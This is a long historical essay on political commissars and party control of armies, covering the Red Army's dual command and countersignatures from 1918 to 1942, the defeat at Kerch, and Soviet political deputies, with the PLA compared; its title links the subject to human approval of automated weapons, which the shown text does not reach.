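# Political commissars and party control inside armies, and what they imply for human approval of automated weapons

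## What a political commissar is

A political commissar is a representative whom a ruling party assigns to a military unit to keep the unit under party control. Some armies have at times given the commissar authority equal to the commander's and required the commissar's agreement before important orders took effect. The best-known cases are the Soviet Red Army, which had commissars on and off between 1918 and 1942, and China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), which has them today.

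### The ruler's problem

Rulers need armed men and cannot be sure whom those men will obey. In the spring of 1793, after the Austrians defeated him at Neerwinden, the French general Charles Dumouriez began negotiating with them. The National Convention, France's revolutionary parliament, had commissioners there to deal with him. Thiers relates in *Histoire de la Révolution française* that Dumouriez arrested them and handed them to the Austrians. His own army then abandoned him, and he fled to the enemy camp. The commissioners had been unable to stop him, and the Convention kept its army because the soldiers would not follow their general.

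Armed forces strong enough to protect a state are also strong enough to threaten it, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, think the usual version of the argument is flawed, because officers who overthrow a government inherit its enemies, so a serious foreign threat tends to keep them loyal. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that an army can be disloyal without staging a coup. It can stand aside while a rebellion or a popular uprising brings the ruler down, and a competent army often survives the change of regime intact.

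In 1918 the Bolsheviks needed trained officers, but most of those in Russia had served the Tsar. Leon Trotsky, who built the Red Army, explained in *Order No.82* (1919) that the new army had hardly any commanders who shared its aims, so he split command between commanders, who ran operations, and commissars, who handled political education and supervision. He expected the split to be temporary. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942), the decree that ended the system for good, likewise traced it to "a certain distrust for the commanding cadres".

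### The vocabulary

The commander directs a unit's military operations and issues its orders. "Political officer" is the general term for anyone who does party work in a unit, with or without power over those orders. Commissars are one kind of political officer. In the PLA, only regiments and larger formations have commissars; battalions have "political directors" and companies have "political instructors" (Allen, Chao and Kinsella, *China's Military Political Commissar System in Comparative Perspective*, 2013). For long stretches the Soviet forces had no commissars, only political deputies (*zampolit* in Russian), who were subordinate to the commander and had no veto.

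A countersignature is a second signature that a commander's order needs to be valid. The opposite arrangement is one-man command (*edinonachalie*), in which the commander alone decides and answers for the unit. The 1942 decree established "complete one-man control" and made commanders responsible for both the political and military life of their units. Western armies have a similar principle, which the US Army calls unity of command.

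A party committee is a separate means of control from a commissar. In a PLA unit, it is the body of leading officers, including the commander and the commissar, that decides major questions collectively.

### Four powers

Writers often say that commissars "controlled" commanders, which can mean at least four things, with very different effects on whether force is used. Suppose a regimental commander wants to attack a town at dawn and the political officer objects.

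A political officer with a veto can stop an attack by refusing to sign the order for it. The Civil War commissar had this power, but he could use it only if he had grounds for believing that the commander had counterrevolutionary motives. Under the April 1918 order translated as *Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars*, his signature vouched that the attack had been ordered for operational and not counterrevolutionary reasons. If he just thought the attack was a bad plan, he could only report his dissatisfaction to the Military Council above him. Read literally, the rule gave him no grounds to block a loyal commander's attack even if it would waste a thousand men or kill most of the townspeople.

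In the PLA, a standing committee of about five or six leading members handles a unit's major decisions, according to *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (Lim, 2026), an article by a Singaporean army officer. The commissar is usually the committee's secretary and the commander its deputy secretary. Voting weakens a commissar's objection, because the commissar has to win over colleagues and may lose. But it also broadens the commissar's role, because the committee can discuss whether the attack is any good, which Trotsky's commissar could complain about but not decide. Lim mentions scholars who think PLA commissars are in practice the junior partners, partly because commanders and their subordinates outnumber political officers on these committees, but he considers the evidence uncertain.

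A political officer who can only report cannot stop an attack, but he can send an account of it to his superiors. *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town* (Matthews, 2022) treats reporting as the core of the job. In its account, political officers watch their units for signs of disloyalty and inform the regime, often through party channels, and the regime then moves against the suspects. Reports can also affect a commander's career. A PLA commissar does not formally evaluate the commander but, as Lim notes, gives input to the commander's direct superior. Similarly, *The Zampolit, the Commander and Unity of Command* (Connolly, 1981), a US Army student paper, found that the Soviet political deputy's part in evaluating and assigning officers partly offset the commander's formal authority. A commander who expects a bad report may well drop a plan before anyone objects to it, but only if the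 people who read the report would disapprove of the plan. If his superiors want harshness, a report that he has been too harsh with the townspeople is no threat to him.

Finally, the political officer may take over the commander's job and give the order himself, or cancel it. In March 1988, during a clash with Vietnamese forces at Johnson South Reef in the South China Sea, the political commissar of the Chinese frigate *Yingtan* replaced the captain and directed the fighting. Lim gives this as an example of commissars stepping in when a commander is incapacitated. Takeovers were also common in the Red Army. By March 1919, Trotsky wrote, thousands of commissars had gained military experience and were taking command of their own units. After a takeover, one person does both jobs, so nobody is left to check the commander by withholding a signature.

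Political officers have held different combinations of these powers. Civil War commissars could veto and report and, by Connolly's account, could arrest a commander for acts they judged counterrevolutionary. The Soviet political deputy of 1980 could report but not veto. The PLA commissar votes and reports, and sometimes takes command.

### Military lawyers, chaplains and the two-person rule

Of a commander's other advisers, military lawyers appear most similar to commissars. In the US forces they advise commanders on law and policy, and their advice can rule out operations that a commander would like to carry out. Lim uses this to defend the commissar, arguing that armies that already accept legal and diplomatic limits have little reason to reject political ones. This is a fair argument, since armies are instruments of policy, but it overlooks the different standards the two advisers apply.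 A lawyer judges whether an order is lawful, and an order from the head of state can fail that test, whereas a commissar judges whether the order serves the party, which an order from the party's leader does almost by definition. A lawyer also leaves the decision to the commander, while a commissar whose countersignature is required can void an order by refusing to sign it.

Chaplains resemble the later Soviet political deputies more than they resemble commissars. Connolly compares the deputies to chaplains, describing how they advised soldiers on family problems and spent a disproportionate amount of time dealing with hygiene and heavy drinking. Unlike a deputy, a chaplain does not judge the commander's political loyalty or help decide his next posting.

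The two-person rule for nuclear weapons looks most like a countersignature. In the United States, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical components, and both people present must know the procedures well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other. In a missile launch centre, two officers must act together to launch. Each guards against the other, and both belong to the same military chain of command. A commissar belongs to the party's separate chain of command and watches a commander who has no matching duty to watch him. The launch officers check only that a launch order is authentic. The rule protects against a rogue officer, but it gives neither officer any say over whether the president should have given the order.

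### Where such officers have served

| Country | Officers | Period | Standing towards the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary France | Representatives on mission | 1792–1795 | Above the generals, often with "unlimited powers" |
| Soviet Union | Political commissars | 1918 to mid-1920s | Equal; countersigned orders |
| | Political assistants | Mid-1920s to 1937 | Subordinate; countersigned party matters only |
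| | Political commissars | 1937–1940 | Equal |
| | Political deputies | 1940–1941 | Subordinate |
| | Political commissars | 1941–1942 | Equal; shared full responsibility |
| | Political deputies | 1942–1991 | Subordinate |
| Republican Spain | Political commissars | 1936–1939 | Present at every level; morale and political instruction |
| Nazi Germany | National Socialist leadership officers | 1943–1945 | Indoctrination; no veto |
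| China | Political commissars, with party committees | Late 1920s to today | Equal, under the party committee |
| Vietnam | Political commissars | In use today | Party's representative in the unit |
| North Korea | Political officers under a General Political Bureau | Korean War or earlier to today | Political organisation alongside the military one |

Sources differ on a few of these dates. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Political commissar* (1993) dates the end of the first Soviet veto to 1924, while Connolly dates one-man command to reforms of 1925, which the army introduced unit by unit and completed only in 1931. The later Soviet reversals came by decree. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940) ended the commissars' second period, the German invasion led to their return eleven months later, and the 1942 decree removed them again. For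 China, Allen and colleagues date the first commissars to 1929, while other accounts start in 1927, when the Communists began setting up party organisations inside their units. Kim (2022), a former North Korean diplomat, argues in *Analysis of Organizational System of NK People's Army* that North Korea's army can be understood only as both a political and a military organisation.

Non-communist governments have also used political commissars, although *Unravelling the myths about political commissars*, a study of the Chinese system, calls them a phenomenon found only in communist societies. That claim holds only if the word is reserved for communists by definition. The French representatives came more than a century before the Bolsheviks, and Nazi Germany copied the institution from the Soviet Union. On Taiwan, the anti-communist Kuomintang, or Nationalist Party, re-established political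 officers in 1950 and, as Allen and colleagues describe, used them for decades to make sure that only reliable men advanced. Matthews prefers the term "political officer" because the role is not exclusively communist. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin has greatly expanded the number and role of such officers in the Russian army, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Concerned About Army's Loyalty, Putin Boosts Role of Political Commissars*. These governments differed in ideology, but they all seem to have doubted their officers.

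### Three kinds of force

Did the second approver restrain the use of force? The answer depends on whose force it was.

Commissars existed to prevent soldiers from turning their weapons on the ruler in a coup or a mutiny. Trotsky's test of counterrevolutionary motive fits that purpose exactly.

Soldiers may also use force that nobody in authority wanted, such as by looting, killing prisoners, or starting a fight without orders. A ruler usually has reasons to dislike this, because it ruins discipline and makes enemies, so the party's people in the unit have reasons to stop it. Trotsky expected them to do so, and in an order of December 1918, reprinted in *The Communist Party and the Red Army*, he rebuked individual Communists in the ranks for failing to act against pillage. The rebuke is evidence that they had this duty and that some of them neglected it.

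When the ruler orders the use of force, such as an offensive, a reprisal or the deployment of troops against a crowd, the order comes from the commissar's own superior. None of the texts cited here gave commissars a right to refuse such an order. On 7 February 1794 the Comité de Salut public, the Committee of Public Safety that directed the French revolutionary government, gave unlimited powers to a deputy it was sending as a representative to the Army of the Alps, so that he could carry out military measures already agreed with him. These powers applied to the army, but a decree printed in the Archives parlementaires bound representatives to conform exactly to the Committee's orders. In the Red Army, an order that a commissar had signed acquired the force of law. Trotsky made the commissar responsible for seeing it obeyed to the letter, on pain of dismissal and prosecution if he connived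 at disobedience. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941), which restored the commissars after the German invasion, required them to exercise "rigid control over the fulfillment of all orders issued by the high command".

A loyalty check is a control used to test whether an officer or an order serves the ruler, regardless of whether the order is lawful or wise. A constraint on the ruler is a control that can stop force the ruler wants to use. Commissars were plainly meant as a loyalty check, and they may also have curbed some indiscipline. It is unclear whether they ever constrained the ruler as well, by design or by accident.

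In practice, it can be hard to tell unauthorised force from ordered force, because rulers sometimes give vague instructions and disown the results. Rulers also regard troops who decline to fire on an uprising as disloyal, which is Paine's second form of disloyalty. A political officer who does the job well makes such refusals less likely, so a second approver who guards against coups may also make it easier for the ruler to order a massacre.

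## The second signature in the Red Army, 1918 to 1942

The Bolsheviks took power without a plan for a standing army. They broke up the imperial army, expected revolution abroad to end the world war, and relied on the Red Guards, small detachments of armed workers. The Guards' first battle against the Germans, at Narva in February 1918, was a disaster, and in March the new state gave up Finland, Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic provinces in the peace of Brest-Litovsk. On 1 April the Red Army had 153,679 soldiers. According to *The Red Army and the Terror*, a doctoral thesis on the army and Stalin's purges, the White forces gathering against it included many former tsarist officers and had far greater military skill.

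### Hiring the tsar's officers

Only other tsarist officers could close that gap. Trotsky began to enlist them as "military specialists" after an agreement of 31 March 1918 on their service. About 8,000 volunteered in the early months, which was too few, so in the summer the government conscripted all former officers in its territory. Former officers made up about 76% of Red Army officers in 1918, 53% in 1919 and 42.5% in 1920, according to incomplete figures from a Soviet military census cited in the thesis. They held a larger share of the top posts. Pygmy Wars' *Commanders in the Red Army*, a hobbyist's page drawing on the Soviet historian A. G. Kavtaradze, gives their share as 85% of front commanders, 82% of army commanders and 70% of division commanders over the whole war. Lenin said in November 1919 that the Bolsheviks could not have created an army without these men.

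Counts of the commissars are much vaguer. Trotsky spoke only of "thousands", and according to the thesis there were not enough of them in 1918. But they outnumbered the officers they watched at the top of the army, where each leading body consisted of one military specialist and two political commissars, according to Trotsky's March 1918 speech *Trotsky on Labor, Discipline, Order*.

Some specialists turned traitor. Mikhail Murav'ev, the army's commander-in-chief and a former lieutenant colonel, mutinied in July 1918 rather than fight the Czechoslovak Legion, which had risen against the Bolsheviks. He died the next day, but his revolt contributed to the loss of Simbirsk. Such cases made the specialists look more dangerous than they were. According to the historian Orlando Figes, 60 specialists deserted to the enemy and another 60 fled from combat between 3 August and 12 November 1919, compared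 with 373 and 416 of the other officers. Specialists were about half of all officers that year, so they seem to have deserted much less often than their colleagues. The comparison may make them look more loyal than they were, because the army kept many of them in training and other rear posts, where they had fewer chances to cross the lines, and commissars were watching the rest.

Besides appointing commissars, the Red Army threatened officers' families to deter defection. In *Holding Families of Officers Hostage*, Trotsky ordered his staffs to send in lists of commanders who had defected, with details of their relatives, so that the authorities could arrest the families. In December 1918 he restricted important posts to specialists whose families lived on Soviet territory. The historian A. Ganin, whom Pygmy Wars cites, found that in practice the authorities left even high-ranking defectors'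 families unharmed, and that in the chaos of the war they could not even keep a register of them. The threat may still have deterred officers who believed it.

### What the signature certified

Under Trotsky's rule of 6 April 1918, a commissar who signed vouched for the commander's motive but not for his plan. The commander alone was responsible for whether an operation succeeded, so the commissar had little to fear from an honest blunder. He had more to fear if the commander turned out to be a traitor, because he had vouched for the man's motive.

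It was hard for a commissar to judge an officer's motive from his orders. In May 1919 a former colonel named Vsevolodov, who commanded the 9th Army, deliberately arranged his front badly and then defected to the Whites. An honest but incompetent commander might have issued the same orders. To detect the treason, a commissar would have had to see that an able officer would have deployed the troops better, and then rule out incompetence. Few commissars could have done that in 1918. Trotsky (1923), in *The Red Army on a Peace Footing*, conceded that at the start the revolutionaries knew little about soldiering, while the career officers were ignorant of the revolution or preferred to be. Commissars had the power to stop treason but often lacked the knowledge to recognise it, and those who had that knowledge were still not allowed to use it to stop an order that was merely foolish.

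The commissar had the least say in operations. In administration and supply, his rights were roughly equal to the commander's, and the two sent their disagreements to higher authorities for arbitration.

The test also left out the people against whom the force was used. In August 1918 the government sent armed detachments into the countryside to requisition grain. Tsiurupa (1918), in *Instructions for Requisitioning Grain*, put each detachment under both a military commander and a political commissar, and the commissar represented the government that wanted the grain.

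### One order, signed and then refused

Suppose that in the summer of 1918 a division commander, formerly a colonel of the tsar's, wants to move a regiment from his left flank to his right. Under the April rule the order would go through these steps:

1. Reports from the front reach the commander and the commissar together, because the commissar is entitled to see the same dispatches.
2. The commander decides on the move and drafts the order. He has to do this in the commissar's presence, but the decision is his.
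3. The commissar reads the draft and considers whether the commander has an operational reason for it. If he thinks so, he signs.
4. The order now has the force of law, and the commissar becomes its enforcer. He has to make sure that the regiment marches, even if he privately thinks it should stay where it is.

Suppose the commissar objects at the third step because he thinks the move will leave the left flank too thin. He could complain to the Military Council above the division, but a complaint did not suspend the order, so the regiment would probably have marched before any answer came. Trotsky did not say whether a commissar had to sign an order he considered foolish. But the commissar could not countermand the order, and refusing to sign would have had the same effect, so presumably he had to sign and complain.

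If a commissar suspected that a commander was deliberately opening the left flank to the Whites by moving a regiment, he could block the order by withholding his signature. The order was then void, and the regiment stayed where it was. The commissar needed "grounds for believing" that the motive was counterrevolutionary, but Trotsky did not define those grounds. Trotsky also set no deadline for a ruling from above and no penalty for a commissar who turned out to be wrong.

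This left a loophole, since a commissar who merely disliked a plan could declare it suspicious. Ioakhim Vatsetis, the former tsarist colonel who succeeded Murav'ev as commander-in-chief, complained to Lenin in April 1919 that every commissar had a "secret desire" to catch staff officers in some treachery. Three months later investigators accused Vatsetis himself of conspiring with the Whites, but the case quickly collapsed.

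A single commissar had less power to block an order in the higher councils. A Military Council's order needed the signatures of its military members and of at least one commissar. Where a council had two commissars, as Trotsky described, the order would stand if one refused but the other signed.

The decrees, orders and histories cited here contain no documented case of a commissar withholding his signature, in the Civil War or afterwards. This does not prove that commissars never blocked an order. A commander who expected a refusal might never have drafted the order, and a quarrel that ended in the commander's arrest would have left a record of the arrest but perhaps not of the unsigned order. Without a documented refusal, however, nobody can point to an attack that the second signature stopped or judge whether stopping it was wise.

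In the better-documented cases, the second signature failed to stop a disloyal commander. Murav'ev mutinied three months after the rule took effect, and Vsevolodov wrecked his own front a year after it did. A commander in open mutiny does not submit his orders for approval, and a missing signature stops a treacherous order only if the troops who receive the order insist on seeing one.

### One-man command, 1923 to 1931

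From the beginning, many officers wanted dual command gone, and the specialists tried to have it abolished as impractical. Mikhail Tukhachevskii, a young tsarist officer who had joined the Bolsheviks early and risen to command a front, published an article in 1920 questioning whether the army needed commissars. He wanted officers to learn to do the political work themselves.

Trotsky had a similar goal but was in less of a hurry. In his order of April 1923 he told commissars to master soldiering and commanders to become political leaders, so that one person could eventually do both jobs. He had just taken a step in this direction in the central administrative and supply offices, partly to save on staff. Some people thought this meant he was about to abolish the commissars, and he had to assure them that he wanted to merge the two posts, not put the commissar under the commander.

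Mikhail Frunze, Trotsky's successor, moved faster. Time magazine reported his announcement that the Revolutionary War Council had decided to abolish dual command. His 1925 reform ended the general requirement that commissars countersign orders, though when each unit changed over depended on its commander's political reliability. The party was giving up a check on many of its own members. According to Connolly, well over three-quarters of corps commanders and almost half of the commanders of companies, regiments and divisions were party members by then.

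In units that still had commissars after 1925, the commissar continued for a while to sign political, mobilisation and operational orders, but he could no longer hold up their execution and could only complain. Commissars in the navy and in the army's national formations kept their full powers.

### Four reversals in five and a half years

The commissars returned in 1937, on 10 May according to *Год 1942 — «учебный»*, a Russian book on the war. The USSR Council of People's Commissars' *Collection of laws and regulations of the Workers' and Peasants' Government* (1937) printed the decision to restore them on 25 May, and a full statute on commissars followed on 15 August. The decision also created military councils in the military districts, so senior commanders had to share authority there too.

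Bruz (2025), in *A Comparative Historical Analysis of the Views of Anglo-American and Soviet Historians*, found that Western historians connect the decision to bring back the commissars with the purge that was about to begin, and stress the commissars' supervisory role. Soviet historians' assessments varied with the date of publication, which makes them hard to rely on. The timing favours the Western reading, because a month after the commissars' return a secret court condemned Tukhachevskii, by then a marshal, to death for treason. The thesis argues that there was no real conspiracy in the army, but that Stalin and the political police had come to believe the army was full of enemies. The purge soon reached the commissars as well.

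Foreign professionals were unimpressed by the system. The Czechoslovak military attaché, Colonel F. Dastich, studied it and wrote that it could only mean divided command. He did not believe that anything peculiar to Russian psychology or Soviet politics would let the Red Army fight well under an arrangement that other armies would not tolerate.

On 12 August 1940 the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet repealed the 1937 statute and replaced the commissars with political deputies. It said that the commissars had completed their basic tasks, that the commanders had grown much stronger in recent years, and that a commander needed full authority as "the absolute director of troops". It did not mention the war with Finland, which had ended five months earlier and in which the Red Army had performed badly against a far smaller opponent. The Presidium kept some oversight of commanders by requiring the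 military councils of districts and armies to supervise political work in corps, divisions and brigades every day.

Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, and on 16 July the Presidium brought the commissars back. It explained that the war had made commanders' work more complicated, and that political workers should help them with military matters and take responsibility at the front, as they had in the Civil War. This time it did not mention distrust. Its order on the commissars' duties contains no countersignature clause, so the 1941 text restored equal responsibility, and we can only infer that a veto came with it. The inference seems fair, because Time's *World Battlefronts*, reporting the abolition of 1942, explained that officers no longer had to consult a political colleague before making a decision.

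Trotsky's commissars of 1918 did not answer for military failure, but by 1941 a commissar was as fully responsible for it as the commander, which gave him a strong reason to interfere in plans. On 3 November 1941 General Georgy Zhukov ordered the commander and the commissar of the 133rd Rifle Division shot in front of their troops for disobeying his instructions on the defence of Ruza, a town west of Moscow. Kudryashov (2023), in *On the way to Stalingrad*, cites the case as one of many summary executions in those months. A commissar who knew of that case would hesitate to support a commander who wanted to retreat.

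On 9 October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, the Presidium abolished the commissars for good. It wrote that the war had proved the commanders' devotion and that the conditions which had justified commissars no longer existed. Keeping them, it added, could become "a drag" on running the troops and put the commissars in a false position. It also ordered more of the militarily trained commissars into command posts. Time magazine calculated that this would supply thousands of officers to replace those who had died that summer.

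### Fear and the need to fight well

There is fairly good evidence that the party imposed commissars when it feared disloyalty. Trotsky gave fear of treason as the reason in 1918, and it is the most likely reason in 1937. The evidence for 1941 is more indirect. The Presidium gave practical reasons, but the army was collapsing, and Connolly points out that people in Ukraine were welcoming the Germans as liberators. The view that the party removed commissars when it needed competent fighting seems less well supported.

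The second half fits the evidence much less well. The 1925 reform came in peacetime, while the army was shrinking. The 1940 change fits if the Finnish war prompted it. But the Soviet Union brought the commissars back in July 1941, when it had rarely needed competent fighting more, and abolished them in October 1942, when the need was about as great. Military need therefore cannot by itself explain why the leadership made opposite choices.

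Stalin was still distrustful in October 1942. Ten weeks earlier he had issued Order No. 227, known as "Not a step back". Kudryashov writes that in the order Stalin saw cowards, panic-mongers and traitors in the ranks and proposed to have them shot on the spot. Kudryashov finds no convincing evidence that desertion or panic had surged that summer.

The cases better fit the explanation that the party gave up the commissar's signature when it had another way to control the commander. In 1925 that control came through party membership. By 1942 Stalin had commanders who had proved themselves in fifteen months of battle, and he also had penal battalions, blocking detachments behind the lines and an established practice of shooting officers. He could do without a commissar's signature and still punish anyone who disobeyed. The shortage of officers gave him a further reason to turn commissars into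 commanders. This explanation is a guess about motives from a handful of cases, and the decrees are weak evidence of motive. In 1940, for example, the Presidium praised the growing strength of the commanders, and eleven months later it put commissars beside them again.

### Mekhlis at Kerch

The defeat most often blamed on a commissar came in the Crimea in May 1942. The Soviet Crimean Front, under General Dmitry Kozlov, held the narrow western end of the Kerch peninsula with three armies and close to 300,000 men. From late February to the second week of April it attacked repeatedly without breaking out. In March Lev Mekhlis joined it as the representative of the Stavka, the Soviet supreme headquarters. Mekhlis headed the Main Political Administration, which ran the army's political officers, and was also a deputy defence commissar. He and Kozlov shared the task of liberating the Crimea.

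*Active Defense, South*, a chapter of a US Army history of the war, sets out the forces, using figures from Aleksandr Vasilevskiy, then a senior officer of the Soviet General Staff:

| | Crimean Front | German and Romanian forces |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions | 21 rifle | 6 German and 3 Romanian for the attack |
| Guns and mortars | 3,577 | 2,472 |
| Tanks | 347 | 180 |
| Aircraft | 400 | up to 400 |

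The German commander, Erich von Manstein, told his superiors in early April that he had too few troops. Hitler then sent him an air corps of the size that normally supported an army group. The Soviet forces were strongest in the north, so Manstein attacked in the south, at dawn on 8 May. His aircraft flew more than 2,000 sorties that day, and by nightfall his infantry had advanced six miles. On the second day his tanks began to turn north behind the Soviet line. Rain delayed them, but they completed the encirclement on 11 May. On the morning of 10 May, the Stavka had ordered the front to withdraw to a fortified line further east. According to Vasilevskiy, the front command took 48 hours to act on the order and then botched the withdrawal. The city and port of Kerch fell within a week of the first attack, and Manstein declared the operation complete on 19 May.

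The Germans counted 170,000 prisoners, but Kudryashov gives 265,000. One Soviet account puts the front's losses at 176,000, with another 120,000 men evacuated. Those two figures add up to roughly the strength the front is supposed to have had. If Kudryashov is right, very few men could have been evacuated unless the front was considerably larger.

Moscow removed Mekhlis from both his posts and lowered his rank. It also demoted Kozlov, along with Kozlov's chief of staff, his chief political officer and two of his three army commanders.

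The case is weaker evidence against commissars than it looks. Mekhlis was an emissary from Moscow who held a higher office than Kozlov, not a unit commissar approving his orders. The front also had its own chief political officer and, since 21 April, had been under a theatre commander, Marshal Semyon Budenny. Kozlov therefore had several people to satisfy, and a rule on countersignatures had created none of their posts. He had more guns than the enemy and almost twice as many tanks, yet he lost his whole position in under two weeks, so it is reasonable to suspect that a muddled headquarters contributed. But that muddle would be evidence against sending a dictator's personal envoy to the front, rather than against requiring a commissar's signature.

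It is also unclear whether the front was supposed to be attacking or defending. Vasilevskiy wrote that in late April the Stavka had told Kozlov and Mekhlis to give up their offensive and prepare a deep defence, especially on their left. According to another Soviet history, they were ready to launch their own attack on the day the Germans struck. Soviet accounts agree that the two men were to blame. Vasilevskiy called them "manifest incompetents", but he had belonged to the high command that supervised them. Kudryashov puts much of the blame for that spring's defeats on Stalin, who had the power to step in during a crisis but instead looked for culprits afterwards.

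The Red Army suffered an equally severe defeat near Kharkov the same month, and Mekhlis was not there. It attacked on 12 May, ran into a prepared enemy and lost more than 270,000 men by the official count. Kudryashov would add about 240,000 prisoners, based on German records. Throughout the first half of 1942 the whole army was attacking with too little preparation and too few shells, and Stalin kept demanding more attacks. Whatever Mekhlis did at Kerch, he was pushing in the direction Stalin wanted.

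Divided command probably did the Red Army some harm, but it is unclear how much. Officers who worked under it complained of it from 1918 on, and the Presidium, which had no reason to disparage its own institution, came close to admitting the harm in 1942. But the Red Army won the Civil War with a commissar beside the commander, and Trotsky thought the arrangement had mostly produced excellent results. In June 1941 the army was under one-man command when the Germans attacked, and it suffered some of its worst defeats in the 24 days before the commissars returned. The Soviet armed forces changed systems too rarely, and too much else changed at the same time, for their history alone to settle the question. This is one reason political scientists have turned to statistical comparisons of many armies.

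## Soviet political deputies, who could report but not veto

From October 1942 until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the political officer in a Soviet unit was a deputy who could not hold up the commander's orders. According to the CIA's *Political Control of the Soviet Armed Forces* (1980), the senior political officer at each level had to countersign all written combat orders during the Second World War. This requirement presumably applied only before October 1942, and it supports the view that the commissars of 1941 had a veto. By 1980, regimental commanders alone signed even the daily orders for political training, the deputy's own subject.

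### The deputy's work

Much of the job was welfare and entertainment. *The Political Officer in the Soviet Army* (O'Grady, 1980), a US Army student paper based mainly on Soviet military writing, lists the deputy's political work as lecturing on ideology and the news, recruiting for the party and its youth league, the Komsomol, running the reading room, arranging films and theatre trips, and making sure the radio worked. On one unit's rail journey to a training area, the deputy organised chess and draughts tournaments. In another story, a soldier receives a telegram saying his mother is ill, but it lacks the authorisation he needs to travel, so the deputy goes to the post office with him and cables the authorities.

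The party also wanted its deputies to be competent soldiers, partly because it thought troops would ignore a lecturer who could not handle their equipment. In 1967 it set up specialised colleges that gave future political officers four years of training. By 1969 students at the Lenin Political-Military Academy spent a third of their time on military subjects. Some deputies flew aircraft or commanded tanks. In March 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops fought over Damansky Island, a political officer took charge after the commander was killed and one of his deputies was wounded. The CIA thought this was unusual, because another line officer normally filled in for an absent commander.

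The deputy's control over party members in the unit was more awkward for the commander. During exercises, the deputy briefed party and Komsomol activists and spread them among the troops. On one airborne exercise, the activists reminded the men how to leave the aircraft and passed around instruction sheets, which sergeants would have done in a Western army. O'Grady thought this blurred the lines of authority, but he found no history of deputies using activists to undermine a commander.

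### Two masters

O'Grady writes that the deputy had "two masters", his commander and the political officer of the next higher unit. The political chain continued through departments and directorates to the Main Political Administration in Moscow, which had the rights of a department of the party's Central Committee. General Aleksei Yepishev, who headed it from 1962 to 1985, answered to the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, for the political reliability of the armed forces. He also kept the defence minister informed about morale and discipline. Deputies had to tell their commanders what they were doing, so the channel was not purely secret.

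The commander had less power over his deputy than over his other subordinates, because he did not write the deputy's efficiency reports and could not discipline him. But the commander's own fitness reports included the deputy's judgement of his political activity and reliability. The CIA describes this as fundamental to the deputy's influence, since the party treated promotions and transfers as political matters.

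The party also received separate reports on the reliability of military personnel from the special departments of the KGB, the political police. In military districts, fleets and armies, the commander sat on a military council with his political chief, his first deputy, his chief of staff and a civilian party secretary. The commander signed and issued the council's orders. A member who disagreed with a decision could report his objection to the council at the next higher level, which would consider it. A senior political officer therefore had a recognised right of appeal, but he could not cancel an order by refusing to sign it.

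The political apparatus had little say in whether the Soviet Union used force. Yepishev was not thought to belong to the Defence Council and had no apparent part in arms control negotiations. His job was to build support for the leadership's military decisions and monitor how the forces carried them out. In April 1979 he went to Afghanistan, officially for the anniversary of its revolution. The CIA suspected he was there to help the leadership decide what to do next, and Soviet troops invaded that December. The trip suggests his advice may have mattered to the Politburo, but not that his organisation could have stopped the invasion.

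### Influence without a veto

Imagine a tank regiment in the late 1970s whose commander wants to cancel two days of political classes so that his crews can practise gunnery before an inspection. His deputy objects. The commander signs the order anyway, and it is valid. Still, the deputy has several ways to make him regret it:

- He can have the matter raised at a party meeting, where the party encouraged members to criticise their commander, even in front of his subordinates.
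- He can inform the political officer at division headquarters, who may ask the division commander to intervene.
- He can describe the commander as politically weak when his next assessment is due.

A commander who expects any of this may leave the classes on the timetable, because his superiors care about political training. They probably care less about how tired the soldiers are, so they may ignore a complaint that he is overworking them.

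The deputy also had reasons to let the commander have his gunnery practice. Under service regulations, both men were judged by their unit's effectiveness, and if the regiment shot badly, the inspectors might blame both of them. A deputy who constantly reported his commander might also seem unable to work with commanders. The CIA concluded that the two men depended on each other and avoided open quarrels, especially at higher levels, where they had more to lose.

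Connolly found a similar picture in short stories that *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the army newspaper, published around 1980. Deputies and commanders in the stories argued over training time, discipline and insubordination, then settled their differences because each needed the other's support. He called this arrangement an unofficial system of checks and balances. But the political apparatus controlled the newspaper and was unlikely to publish stories in which a deputy ruined a good commander or covered up for a bad one. The stories show that such disputes were familiar to readers, but they are poor evidence of how the disputes usually ended.

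### Conflict, shared interests or alliance

Western scholars disagreed about whose side the political officer was on. Roman Kolkowicz, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, portrayed the party and the army as rivals. His *The Soviet Army and the Communist Party* (1966) argued that modern weapons had turned officers from expendable commanders into technical experts whom the state could hardly replace. He expected officers to use this leverage to demand more for defence, and thought they might alter or abandon policies aimed at détente with the West. On this view, the party needed political officers because the army's interests were diverging from the party's.

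His evidence came largely from the controls themselves. RAND's *Political controls in the Red Army* (1966) describes overlapping networks of party committees, cells and denunciation sessions, through which even subordinates could criticise a commander. Officers were never quite sure of their standing. Party leaders recognised that this damaged morale and efficiency, but accepted it in exchange for detailed control. In *A General and the Apparatchiks*, Kolkowicz (1966) recounts the case of a Major General Rogatiuk, whom the party tried for "uncommunist" behaviour in a ritual meant to humiliate him. The story appeared in the Soviet Union as a warning to other officers. It is good evidence of what the party wanted officers to fear, but not of how often officers were treated this way.

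In the 1970s William Odom, a US Army officer and political scientist, argued that senior officers were part of the party's own ruling apparatus and shared most of its values, rather than forming an opposing camp. In arguments about budgets or strategy, there were officers and party officials on each side. Party membership figures are consistent with his view. By O'Grady's estimate, about 90 per cent of officers belonged to the party or the Komsomol, and in 1976 military men held 20 of the 287 voting seats on the Central Committee. But membership is an imperfect measure of belief, because ambitious officers had good reason to join whatever they thought of the party. The Central Committee seats also carried more prestige than power, since the Politburo made the decisions.

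In *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority* (1979), Timothy Colton kept the distinction between party and army but argued that the party's organs inside the army had few of the features of an effective control. On his account, political officers were usually their commanders' allies, who lived in the same garrisons and wanted the same units to succeed. If so, the army's long record of obedience needs another explanation, such as the party's willingness to give officers the weapons, status and careers they wanted.

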